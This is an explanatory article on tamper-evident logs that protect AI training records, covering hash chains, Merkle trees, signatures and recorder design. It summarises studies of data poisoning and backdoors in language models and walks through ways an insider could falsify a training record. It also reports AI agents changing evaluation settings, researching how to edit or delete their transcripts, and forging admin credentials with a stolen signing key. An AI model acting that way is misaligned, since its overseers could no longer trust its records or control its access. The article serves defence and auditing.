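# Tamper-evident logs that keep insiders from rewriting AI training records

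## Who could rewrite a training record, and what a log can protect

A provenance record shows which data, code, settings and graders went into training an AI model, and when. Developers already keep similar records because engineers need them to diagnose training runs that go wrong. The record becomes evidence when a developer discovers that someone has poisoned a model. Poisoning means slipping material into a model's training so that the finished model behaves as the poisoner wants. The usual aim is a backdoor, which makes the model act normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or file path, and then do something its developer never intended.

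Training records are little use as evidence if the culprit can edit them, and the people best placed to poison a training run often have write access to its records. A tamper-evident log stores entries so that anyone who kept a short fingerprint of the log's earlier state can detect later changes to the entries it covers. The technique is well established outside AI, where public logs built this way already record the certificates that authenticate websites.

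How much a tamper-evident log protects depends on who is trying to rewrite the record. An insider is any person or AI agent with legitimate access to the training systems or their records. An insider acting alone has to get past colleagues who want to catch them. A dishonest developer is harder to guard against, because the people who want the record changed control the whole organisation, including its keys and storage. A measure that stops a lone insider may do nothing to stop them.

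### What a training run leaves behind

A large language model usually goes through several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks inside an environment (the software that presents the task and reacts to what the model does), a grader scores each attempt, and the training code makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training leaves behind the data and the order in which the model saw it, the environments and graders, the code, the settings, and the weight snapshots (copies of the model's parameters saved along the way).

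Changing any one setting in a training run produces a somewhat different model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings for a small agent that types commands into a terminal. The last training stage alone has about twenty, including 32 tasks per batch, 16 attempts at each task, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a penalty of 0.02 for drifting away from the starting model.

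An investigator needs these records because a finished model is poor evidence of how it was trained. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during pretraining, and it still worked after clean later stages of training. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model scored 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, and the clean model of the same size scored 58.3%.

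Questioning the model directly does not help much either. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views, and then tried five interrogation techniques. Auditors who did not know which politician the model favoured detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even when they knew what kind of user triggered it. Knowing the politician raised the best result to 17%. A second language model that read samples of the training conversations did better. It picked out poisoned examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, though its precision dropped as that share fell.

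Reading the training data will not always reveal an attack. Some published attacks use examples so innocuous that a language model fails to filter them out even when it is given an exact description of how the attack works. The record can still narrow the search. Once investigators know the trigger, they can test the weight snapshots in order, find when in training the behaviour appeared, and check what changed at that point and who changed it.

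Investigators will want the clean data as well as the suspicious part. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned examples, 58.7% when they made up 30% of the set, and 0% when they made up all of it. An investigator who recovered only the poisoned file and retrained a model on it would not see the backdoor, and might well conclude that the file was harmless.

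Keeping the graders in the training record is also not enough. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) implanted a backdoor during reinforcement learning by using about 200 poisoned tasks, without changing the grader.

### How small the poison can be

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word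 fragments). In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

The figure of 250 documents for making a model produce gibberish does not seem to hold for goals more useful to an attacker. Hu and colleagues tried to make an agent download and run a script of the attacker's choosing. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five configurations they tried. With 2,500, a model of 4 billion parameters produced the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it. Each of these figures comes from a single training run. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the rate averaged 92.7% for the more effective of their two triggers, a file path containing the name of an AI company.

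The gap between 250 documents and 500,000 matters much less to an insider than to an outsider who has to plant text on the public web, because someone with write access to the corpus can add half a million files about as easily as a few hundred. Half a million files were still only a thousandth of that corpus, so nobody is likely to find them by browsing.

### Who might want the record changed

In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider four kinds of attacker: nation-states, which they think are the most likely, then insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. These categories are a sensible way to sort motives, but what a log can protect depends on which systems the attacker can reach. This section therefore distinguishes five positions by the access each gives an attacker.

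A training engineer has daily access to the data, the graders and the weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff have this access even though their actions are less visible than an executive's. Engineers can usually edit ordinary files and databases, and they can also edit the log if their own team runs it.

A log administrator may know nothing about training but holds the log's signing key and can replace its contents. Administrators have little reason of their own to change the record of which grader a training run used. They are the most useful accomplice, though, if they work with the engineer or a superior pressures them.

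An executive often has the authority to override security controls. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence the internal review that follows. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* names an executive at an AI company among the people a model might secretly serve. An executive who acts alone is still a lone insider, but once nobody inside the company can refuse the executive's instructions, the threat is a dishonest developer. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

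A log records an outsider with stolen credentials as the employee who lost them. In Banerjee and Aarne's opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese operatives phish several engineers at an AI company, study its data filters from the inside, and then flood public code repositories with text that the filters will miss. The company finds out nine months after release. An accurate record would have shown which files the model was trained on and where they came from, but it would not have stopped the attack, because the poisoned text came in by the normal route.

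AI agents also hold legitimate access, because developers already use them to write code and run experiments. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably lacked the skill to sabotage a training run, but that judgement soon became outdated. OpenAI said, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026), that its own agents changed evaluation settings on its research computers in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents that month had also researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts, mistakenly believing that a scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

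Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from a research organisation, sorts developers' preparedness into three plans. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits its trained models, and tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B omits the tracking. Plan C also omits the protection against swaps, leaving only the audits. The author suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C and expects that even Plan B would eventually fail.

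The author also thinks it more likely than not that companies will reach Plan A before these attacks can become catastrophic, because very capable AI will have sped up the engineering. The author acknowledges that both predictions are guesses. The optimistic one relies on highly capable AI to help build the records, but the note also lists misaligned AI as a possible attacker. If defenders turn out to need a record of all training data, companies will have to start building the recording system well before they need it, and they can't go back and record a run that has already finished.

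### The swapped grader

Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning for 20,000 steps. At each step, the model produces 4,096 rollouts (recorded attempts at a task), the grader scores them, and the training code adjusts the weights. The full run produces about 82 million rollouts.

At step 12,000, an insider replaces the grader with one that also rewards a hidden behaviour. The remaining 8,000 steps, with nearly 33 million rollouts, push the model towards it. Months later, the company finds the behaviour and begins investigating how it got there. The insider then tries to alter the record to show that the original grader was used throughout.

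### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the grader's code flips about half of those bits. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are good evidence that two files are identical.

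A hash protects a file only if somebody keeps the hash where the person rewriting the file cannot reach it. Suppose the training system stores the insider's version of the grader, *g′*, with its hash, *H(g′)*, beside it. The insider can put back the original grader, *g*, and replace the stored hash with *H(g)*, and the file and hash will still match. Most of the design of a tamper-evident log follows from this. The log condenses a run's history into something small enough to share, which the developer then gives to people the insider does not control. A Merkle tree, or tree of hashes, can do this because its single top hash, the root, fixes every entry beneath it.

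A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key *sk* and gives out a matching public key *pk*. Signing a message *m* produces a value *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and anyone can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *σ*), which succeeds only if someone holding *sk* signed exactly that message. A valid signature does not establish that the message is true or when it was signed, and it does not stop the key's holder from signing a second, contradictory message. A log administrator with the key could rebuild a log of 20,000 entries and sign the new root in under a second. Keys also get stolen. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key of an internal software-package service and forged administrator credentials.

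A commitment is a published value that binds its maker to data without revealing the data. The simplest kind takes a random string *r* of fixed length, joins it to the data, and publishes the hash of the two together:

*c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *g*)

To open the commitment, the developer later reveals *r* and *g*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The commitment is binding because the developer could pass off a different grader only by finding another pair with the same hash. The random string *r* keeps the grader hidden. Without it, an outsider who suspected one of ten known graders could hash all ten and see which one matched. A developer can therefore commit publicly to a grader before a run and keep the code secret, but the commitment doesn't prove that the run used that grader.

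Forethought refers to "tamper-proof" records, as do Banerjee and Aarne. Taken literally, the term means that nobody can change the records. Cryptography by itself only makes records tamper-evident, which means that anyone who checks can detect a change. If the insider deletes the swapped grader's code, for example, the log still holds the file's hash, so investigators know that a file is missing, but they can't reconstruct it from the hash. Preserving the file requires another safeguard, such as write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date.

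### Seven ways to falsify the record

The defenses against these attacks use checkpoints and witnesses. A checkpoint is a statement of the log's size and root hash, signed with the log's key. A witness is an independent party that checks each new checkpoint against the previous one and countersigns it.

| What the rewriter does | In the example | What answers a lone insider | What answers a dishonest developer |
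|---|---|---|---|
| Edits an entry | Overwrites the new grader's hash with the original's | A Merkle-tree log, whose root no longer matches the checkpoint that colleagues kept | Outside witnesses, who keep checkpoints that the company cannot take back |
| Deletes something | Removes the entry for the swap, or wipes the new grader's code | The log, for the entry; write-once storage, for the code | Witnesses, for the entry; a copy in storage that someone else controls, for the code |
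| Cuts off the end | Rolls the log back to step 11,999 and writes a cleaner ending | A later checkpoint in a colleague's hands | A later checkpoint in a witness's hands |
| Backdates | Writes an approval for the grader today and dates it to the week of the run | A timestamp from a service the insider does not run | A timestamp from a service outside the company |
| Shows two histories | Gives investigators one log and the security team another | Comparing checkpoints, which witnesses make routine | Witnesses who will countersign only one history |
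| Leaves something out | Swaps the grader and makes no entry | Automatic entries at every step, so that a gap shows | Checking the recorded run against the finished model |
| Records a falsehood at the start | Logs the original grader's hash while the new grader runs | Having the system that runs the grader write the entry, with no engineer in between | Checking the recorded run against the finished model, with outside auditors able to do it |

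Deleting entries from the end of a log is easy to overlook because the remaining entries still form a valid tree. Only someone who has a record of the log's larger size can detect the deletion, so the most recent entries are the least safe. If the developer sends out a checkpoint every 500 steps, an insider who acts before the next one can remove up to 500 steps of history that nobody else has a record of.

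Showing different histories to different readers requires control of the log, so the threat comes mainly from the administrator or the company. Each version can have valid signatures and a consistent tree, so two readers who never compare their versions won't notice the difference.

Hashes cannot show that an entry was false or left out when the log was written. If the insider had arranged for a false entry at step 12,000, there would have been nothing to rewrite later, and the log would have preserved that entry like any other. The main remedy against a lone insider is to limit who can write which entries. An engineer who can change the grader should not also be able to write the entry that identifies it. A dishonest developer controls both the grader and the entry, so the only remaining check is to compare the record with the model that the run is supposed to have produced, for instance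 by repeating parts of the training.

A log with outside witnesses still makes it harder for a dishonest developer to falsify its training record. Without one, the developer can wait until someone finds the hidden behaviour, see what the investigators ask for, and write a history to match. If the log is witnessed, the developer has to choose its false story during the run, before anyone knows which steps will matter, and keep 20,000 steps of entries consistent with it.

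## Deciding what each entry records and who may write it

How useful a tamper-evident log is to an investigator depends on what its entries contain and who or what writes them. The developer has to decide both before the training run starts.

### The fields of an entry

Checklists for repeatable experiments are a reasonable starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the code version, environment version, configuration, random seeds, weight snapshots, hardware and software, and a manifest of the dataset. The list has no separate line for the grader. A log meant to catch a swapped grader needs one. An entry for step 12,000 of the example run might look like this:

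| Field | Contents | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | Entry 12,143 of this run | Whether an entry is missing |
| Step number | 12,000 | Where in the run the entry belongs |
| Data | Hashes of the shards (the files that make up the dataset) in use | Which files the model trained on |
| Environment | Hash of a snapshot of the environment | Whether the tasks behaved as designed |
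| Grader | Hash of the scoring code and everything it depends on | Whether the grader changed, and when |
| Code and container | Hashes of the training code and of the software package it runs in | Whether someone altered the training program |
| Settings | Hash of the full configuration, random seed and data order | Which examples this step should have used |
| Weights | Hash of the latest weight snapshot, from step 11,800 | Which saved model belongs to this point |
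| Rollouts | The number 4,096 and one root hash | Whether a given rollout was part of the step |
| Recorder | Identity and signature of the process that wrote the entry | Who vouches for all of the above |

The data field has to cover everything that affects learning, including labels. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a dataset of about 9,600 clips. The resulting classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The audio files had not changed, so hashes of the audio alone would not have revealed the attack. Dahme's proposed defence hashes each clip's identifier and label together with its files. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) instead builds its dataset hash from a list of document IDs. If those IDs are ordinary names, an insider can replace a document's text without changing the hash.

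A grader also includes more than its scoring script. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes programs and a formal verifier, which checks code against a specification, determines the reward, so the paper treats the verifier's version as part of the experiment's specification. The reward also depends on the code that interprets the verifier's output and on the time limit, because a timeout counts as a failure. The training system in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) can combine several reward functions using adjustable weights. An insider could raise one of those weights and change what the model learns without editing any scoring code, so the grader's hash has to cover the weights too.

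*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, has the model's owner publish the random seeds, data order, learning-rate schedule and numerical precision before training starts. Anyone with the dataset can then work out which examples each step should use, and an extra batch would contradict the record. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL* points out that an identical rerun depends not only on the seed but also on how the work was scheduled across machines, so the record should include that schedule too.

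Some of the record can't be written before training starts. *SciCheck* (2026) criticises an earlier provenance system for assuming that every task can be fully specified before it runs, which isn't true of deep learning. Its remedy includes a commitment to the weights after each epoch, or pass through the data. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces its own training examples during the run. A sensible log therefore starts with one entry that fixes the plan and adds others as training proceeds.

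Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow for a large model, so the example entry repeats the hash of the latest snapshot. If the developer saves a snapshot every 200 steps, investigators who find a backdoor in one snapshot but not the one before it have 200 entries to examine. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cover every step by hashing a small mathematical projection of the weights. Their "witness" is a certificate of training, not an outside party. On a model with 2 billion parameters, their whole system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

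The sequence number and step number have to be separate because training runs crash. After a crash at step 11,950, the job might restart from the snapshot at step 11,800 and repeat 150 steps. The step number goes back, but the sequence number keeps rising, and an entry for the restart identifies the snapshot. If the log used only step numbers, an insider could delete part of it and blame the gap on a crash.

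### Putting the bytes in one standard form

A hash depends on exact bytes, and software can write the same settings in many ways. If one program writes a learning rate as 0.00002 and another writes it as 2e-05, the hashes differ, and investigators can't tell from the hashes whether the setting changed or only its formatting. The recorder should therefore convert every entry to a canonical form, with a fixed field order, number format and text encoding, before hashing it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes an early Microsoft Research design that does this with canonical versions of two common data formats, JSON and CBOR.

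The opposite mistake, encoding two different events the same way, is more dangerous. If a recorder joins the step number and the task number with no separator, "step 12, task 345" and "step 123, task 45" both become 12345. Both events then have the same hash, and an insider can claim that it stood for either one.

Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, gives two conditions that rule out both mistakes. The encoding must be deterministic, so the same event always produces the same bytes, and injective, so two different events always differ in at least one field. Kao proves that an insider who could make one entry fit two events could also find two inputs with the same hash. Liu and Sharma also mark each item with its type, so no one can present a hash of one kind of data as a hash of another.

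Some uses call for a hash that covers only part of an entry. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) logs every environment transition and weight update in reinforcement learning. For each update, it adds a hash of only the step number, the gradient (the direction in which the step adjusts the weights), and the weights before and after, so that two recordings of the same update match even if they are in different logs. The log still needs a hash of the whole entry, because otherwise an insider could edit the remaining fields without detection.

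### Refusing inputs that nobody has logged

Logging every step automatically lets reviewers notice a missing entry, but not an inaccurate one, such as an entry that lists nine data files when the model trained on ten.

The log can't detect that kind of omission, so the remedy has to come from the training system. Under a rule called commit-before-use, the data loader (the program that feeds training data to the model) rejects any input without proof that the log already contains it. Some web browsers apply the same rule when they refuse unlogged certificates. For a data file, the rule works like this:

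1. The recorder hashes the file and submits the hash to the log.
2. The log returns a signed checkpoint and an inclusion proof, which is a handful of hashes showing that the entry is in the log.
3. The loader reads the file into memory, hashes those bytes, and checks the result against the entry, the proof and the checkpoint.
4. If anything fails to match, the loader stops the run and alerts someone outside the training team.

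An insider now has to log the poisoned file or keep it out of the run. Step 3 hashes the bytes in memory because an insider could otherwise change the file on disk after the check.

Dahme built a small version, in which the training program checks the dataset's root hash before loading anything and aborts on a mismatch. Stokes and colleagues allow the check to run once before training or continuously as data streams in. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) uses a similar rule to protect the people who supply the data. Their devices upload data only after checking that a public log contains the server's software and the policy for processing that data.

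The rule also needs to cover graders and environments. In the example, the training code would accept a score only from a grader whose hash is already in the log. Rollouts don't exist before the run, but the recorder can log each step's rollouts and scores before the training code updates the weights. Waiting for the log 20,000 times could slow training. A developer might let the run get ten steps ahead of the log, but an insider would then have up to ten steps that the log does not yet cover.

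Commit-before-use gives investigators a record of each input file's hash and who submitted it. It doesn't make the input safe, because an insider can still log a poisoned file under an ordinary name, and the loader will accept it.

An insider who can edit the loader can remove the check, verify one file and train on another, or add examples after the loader has finished. Recording the loader's hash doesn't help if the loader itself reports it, because an altered loader can report the hash of the original. A separate service that launches training jobs could hash the loader and refuse to start an unapproved version. The administrator of that service could still cheat, but an engineer on the training team would need the administrator's help. None of this stops a dishonest developer, who also controls the launch service.

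### Who signs the entries

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats each signed record as a claim "as attested by identity A". How far the record can be trusted then depends on what A could have known and whether A had a reason to lie.

A person's signature is useful for decisions, because an engineer who signs off on a new grader takes responsibility for it and can explain the choice later. But nobody can carefully review and sign 20,000 entries, and an engineer who signs a statement about which grader ran may be guessing or hiding their own tampering. The training job handles the real inputs and can sign at every step, but anyone who can change its code can make it sign a false entry.

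*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that keeps the signing key away from both the engineer and the engineer's code. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a single record of the run. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

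The larger drawback is that users can't run their own code. The prototype supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. I don't expect a frontier developer to accept such a restriction, because its engineers constantly change the training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform would not detect a poisoned dataset in a valid format, and that someone who stole its signing key or bypassed the recording step could defeat it.

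It is more practical to run the recorder as a separate process that training engineers can't modify. The recorder reads the inputs directly and signs the step entries, while people sign approvals for changes. When the insider swaps the grader at step 12,000, the recorder logs a new hash that has no matching approval, and an automatic comparison can flag the mismatch the same day.

Signing should also start early, because signing a model at release can't reveal what happened before then. CoSAI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release, and recommends attestations at both points. It also discusses short-lived certificates, which limit how long a stolen signing key is useful. Liu and Sharma use each key for only one record and derive the next key from it with a one-way function. As long as the recorder erases its old keys, a thief who copies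 the key at step 12,000 can forge later entries but can't re-sign earlier ones.

A developer could also have two teams run separate recorders. One might record what the training job consumed, and the other, at the storage system, might record which files the job requested. An insider would then have to falsify both records in matching ways. The second recorder adds little protection if it copies what the first one reports, or if the same administrator can edit both records.

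Two recorders will also disagree for innocent reasons. Storage systems often fetch files that a job never uses, and jobs request files again after a crash. The teams would need to agree in advance which mismatches matter, or staff will learn to ignore the alarms. A second recorder is worth that trouble as protection against a lone insider, but it protects much less against a dishonest developer, because both teams answer to the same leadership.

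### One entry per run, per step or per rollout

A single entry per run adds little overhead, but it may not show that an insider swapped the grader partway through. An entry written at the start describes the original grader. If the recorder waits until the end, the entry may describe only the replacement, and the insider has had the whole run to interfere with the evidence.

At the other extreme, the developer could log every rollout. The example run would need about 82 million entries. At one kilobyte each, they would take up 82 gigabytes, which is small compared with the rollouts themselves. The bigger difficulty is that the developer would have to sign 4,096 entries and obtain proofs for them at every step, and outsiders would have to keep up with the log.

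The usual compromise is to put the rollouts of each step into their own Merkle tree and log only its root. The main log then has about 20,000 entries, or 20 megabytes at the same entry size. If investigators later want to check one rollout, the developer gives them the rollout and 12 hashes (because 2¹² = 4,096), which anyone can use to check it against the logged root. The developer still has to store the rollouts and their hashes.

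*INTELLECT-3* describes thousands of rollouts running at once, with scoring requests handled independently. Rollouts therefore finish in an unpredictable order, so the recorder should sort them by task and attempt number before building that smaller tree. Because the work is spread across many processes, an insider might replace the grader on just one of them, and a single grader hash for the whole step might not reveal the change. Each rollout's record should therefore include its score and the hash of the grader that produced it.

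Stokes and colleagues considered hashing each minibatch of training data, the group of examples behind one weight update. Developers often choose minibatch size by experiment, so the dataset's creator would have to prepare a separate set of hashes for every size developers might try. Hashing individual examples, or small fixed blocks of them, avoids this. The log entry for each training step can then list the examples or blocks in its minibatch.

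### Salting the hashes

Outsiders can test guesses about training files the same way they test guesses about graders. A publisher who suspects that a developer trained on a particular book could search the log for the hash of the book's file. Liu and Sharma deliberately designed their public leaderboard to allow this kind of check. It compares hashes of short stretches of training text with known collections, then shows what share of the text it recognised and where that text came from. This helps open research, but a commercial developer may want to keep its data sources secret.

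The remedy is again a commitment with a random string, called a salt. Each file needs its own salt, because an auditor who is given one can use it to test guesses about anything else committed with it. Each rollout also needs its own, since some rollouts may be short enough to guess.

For graders, the recorder should create one salted commitment for each version and repeat it at every step until the version changes. Outsiders would then see a change at step 12,000 without learning anything about either grader. If the recorder chose a new salt at every step, the same grader would produce 20,000 different commitments, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed. Entries should also have a fixed size because, as Kao notes, a record's length can reveal what kind of data it describes.

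An insider who can't alter the log might instead delete the salt for the swapped grader. Even if the file survives, nobody can then prove that it matches the commitment. The developer therefore needs to protect salts as carefully as the files and keep copies that the training team can't delete. A developer could also falsely claim to have lost a salt, so an audit agreement should treat any commitment that the developer can't open as a failed check.

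### Two recording systems in practice

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, which records how a training pipeline uses each example. Hooks in the pipeline log events such as an example's assignment to the training or test set and its use in training. FG-Trac also estimates how much each example influenced the model's predictions. It gathers the logs into a Merkle tree and posts the root to a blockchain, where the developer can't replace it unnoticed.

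On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, FG-Trac raised the time per epoch from 9.31 to 9.47 seconds, an increase of less than 2%. After 100 epochs, the logs took up about 1.2 gigabytes, more than six times the size of the uncompressed images. On two brain-scan datasets, epochs took 2.48 and 2.93 times as long. Those epochs lasted about half a second or less without FG-Trac, and Chen and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to storing gradients for the influence estimates. A basic provenance record doesn't need those estimates, so I think the higher figures are a poor guide to how much time logging alone adds.

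FG-Trac offers little protection against an insider who can edit the pipeline. Chen and colleagues say it doesn't address operators who bypass or suppress logging before the commitment. Their pseudocode posts the root only after the training loop ends, although the text describes periodic commitments. Until a root is posted, anyone with access to the log files can change them. FG-Trac also replaces user IDs with unsalted SHA-256 hashes. If the IDs were seven-digit numbers, someone who obtained the logs could hash all ten million possibilities and identify every user.

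*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes an Intel Labs prototype that places the recorder further from the training code, in a sidecar, which is a separate container alongside the training job. The sidecar hashes each stage's inputs and outputs, and checks incoming files against known good hashes in the log. Trusted hardware isolates the job and supplies the key that signs the record. The prototype then stores the record in a modified version of Rekor, an open-source transparency log.

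In preliminary tests on fine-tuning two language models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from producing the records. Spoczynski and colleagues don't break the figure down by model, and the tests don't show how much overhead Atlas would add to a large run. The researchers leave support for training across several protected machines to future work and describe attestation of GPUs and other accelerators as a gap. The design doesn't address physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing.

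Atlas is better suited than FG-Trac to catching an insider who tampers with a running job, but it can't detect a poisoned file whose hash someone has registered as good. It also relies on the log's operator being honest, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors to run some of these logs themselves. In those cases, outsiders have no independent protection against a dishonest developer unless they keep their own copies of the log's checkpoints.

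## Building the log so that a changed entry shows

A log can use either a chain or a tree of hashes to condense its entries into one short value. The chain is simpler, but both have the same main weakness.

### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

h(t) = H(entry(t), h(t−1))

The first entry has no predecessor, so the developer chooses a fixed starting value for h(0), such as a string of zeros.

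Suppose the example run ends with 20,000 entries, and the insider edits entry 12,143, which records the swapped grader. The edit changes h(12,143). That hash is an input to h(12,144), so h(12,144) changes too, and so on up to h(20,000). The edit changes 7,858 hashes. A colleague who kept a copy of any one of the original 7,858 can recompute that hash from the stored entries and see that the result doesn't match the copy.

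An insider who holds the whole chain can also recompute the 7,858 hashes in well under a second and overwrite the old ones. Only the colleague's copy then reveals the edit, as with a single hash stored beside its file.

Hash chains are also slow to check. Someone who has only h(20,000) and wants to verify entry 12,143 needs that entry, the hash before it, and all 7,857 later entries. At one kilobyte per entry, that is about 8 megabytes, which is manageable for a log with one entry per step. The amount of data becomes a serious problem when the log covers individual rollouts. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log of 80 million events, close to the 82 million rollouts in the example run. Proving that a hash chain of that size contains one randomly chosen event would take an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes. The paper's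 tree-based log needs about 3 kilobytes for the same proof.

### From a chain to a tree

A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then combines the hashes in pairs until only the root is left. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, specified a version of this tree for public logs of website certificates. The revised specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), kept the tree and added step-by-step procedures for checking proofs. The tree needs two formulas:

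leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

A leaf is the hash of an entry, and a node is the hash of the two hashes below it. The symbols 0x00 and 0x01 stand for single bytes with the values 0 and 1.

Entries pair up evenly at every level only when their number is a power of two. For any other number, the log puts the largest power of two smaller than the total in the left branch and the remaining entries in the right, then applies the same rule within each branch. A log of 20,000 entries has 16,384 on the left and 3,616 on the right. Repeated splitting leaves five complete blocks, of 16,384, 2,048, 1,024, 512 and 32 entries.

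The hash at the top of a complete block never changes, so the log can add entries using only the top hashes of its current blocks, without revisiting old entries. Whenever the two newest blocks are the same size, the log merges them into one, like carrying a digit in addition.

Bitcoin's tree, which summarises the transactions in each block, hashes an unpaired item with itself, so the list A, B, C has the same root as A, B, C, C. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, an attacker could have used a duplicated transaction to make Bitcoin software reject a valid block. Developers fixed the flaw after someone reported it in 2012, but a variation returned to the software in 2016. In the certificate logs' tree, an unpaired hash moves up until it has a partner, and the number of entries determines the tree's shape.

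### Why leaves and nodes have different prefixes

The 0x00 and 0x01 bytes stop anyone from passing off part of the tree as an entry, or the reverse. Without them, a node would be the hash of two 32-byte hashes joined together, and an entry consisting of those same 64 bytes would have the same hash.

An insider could exploit this in four steps:

1. Write a false approval for the new grader, but don't log it.
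2. Log a 64-byte entry whose second half is the hash of the false approval. The first half can be anything.
3. Months later, present the approval to investigators and claim that it was in the log all along.
4. Give them the first half of the 64-byte entry as though it were a neighbouring hash in the tree.

The investigators would hash the approval, join the result to the supposed neighbour, and hash the pair, which would give the hash of the 64-byte entry. The rest of the calculation would then produce the genuine root, even though nobody had logged the approval.

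Bitcoin has this weakness because its tree does not distinguish leaves from nodes, as *leaf node weakness in bitcoin merkle tree design* (2018) explains. Bitcoin Optech notes that the attack on Bitcoin is feasible but takes a lot of computation, because the 64 bytes must also form a valid transaction. Against a log that accepted arbitrary bytes as entries, the attack would take almost none. Developers were still discussing repairs to Bitcoin in 2026. One proposal, *Prohibit Merkle Internal Node Preimages That Encode Minimal 64-Byte Transactions*, would reject proofs that use such a transaction as a node without banning 64-byte transactions.

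The prefixes make every leaf calculation start with one byte and every node calculation with another, so a leaf and a node can have the same hash only if somebody finds two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A checkpoint also includes the number of entries in the log, which determines how many hashes the proof for any given entry should have. The 2021 checking procedure rejects a proof of the wrong length, including one that extends a level below the real entries.

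### An inclusion proof by hand

Laurie and colleagues illustrate both kinds of proof with a tree of seven entries. The diagram below uses their letters for the hashes, and it numbers the entries from 0 to 6. Suppose entry 3 records the insider's new grader.

```
                 root
              /        \
            /            \
          k                l
        /   \            /   \
       g     h          i     j
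      / \   / \        / \    |
     a   b c   d      e   f   |
     |   | |   |      |   |   |
     0   1 2   3      4   5   6
```

The letters *a* to *f* and *j* are the leaf hashes of the seven entries. Node *g* combines *a* and *b*, *h* combines *c* and *d*, and so on up the tree. Entry 6 has no partner, so its leaf hash, *j*, pairs directly with *i*.

An investigator has a checkpoint with the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The log supplies the entry, its position, and three hashes, *c*, *g* and *l*. The investigator then computes:

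1. *d* = H(0x00 ‖ entry 3)
2. *h* = H(0x01 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*)
3. *k* = H(0x01 ‖ *g* ‖ *h*)
4. root = H(0x01 ‖ *k* ‖ *l*)

If the final value matches the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. Swapping *c* and *d* would give a different hash, so a successful check also shows that the entry is in position 3.

The investigator doesn't have to trust the three hashes, because a false value for *c* would produce the wrong root. The proof doesn't need a signature, since only the checkpoint is signed. The investigator learns nothing about the other six entries beyond a few hashes that cover them.

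The proof for entry 0 is *b*, *h* and *l*, and the proof for entry 4 is *f*, *j* and *k*. The proof for entry 6 is only *i* and *k* because its leaf is one level closer to the root.

### A consistency proof by hand

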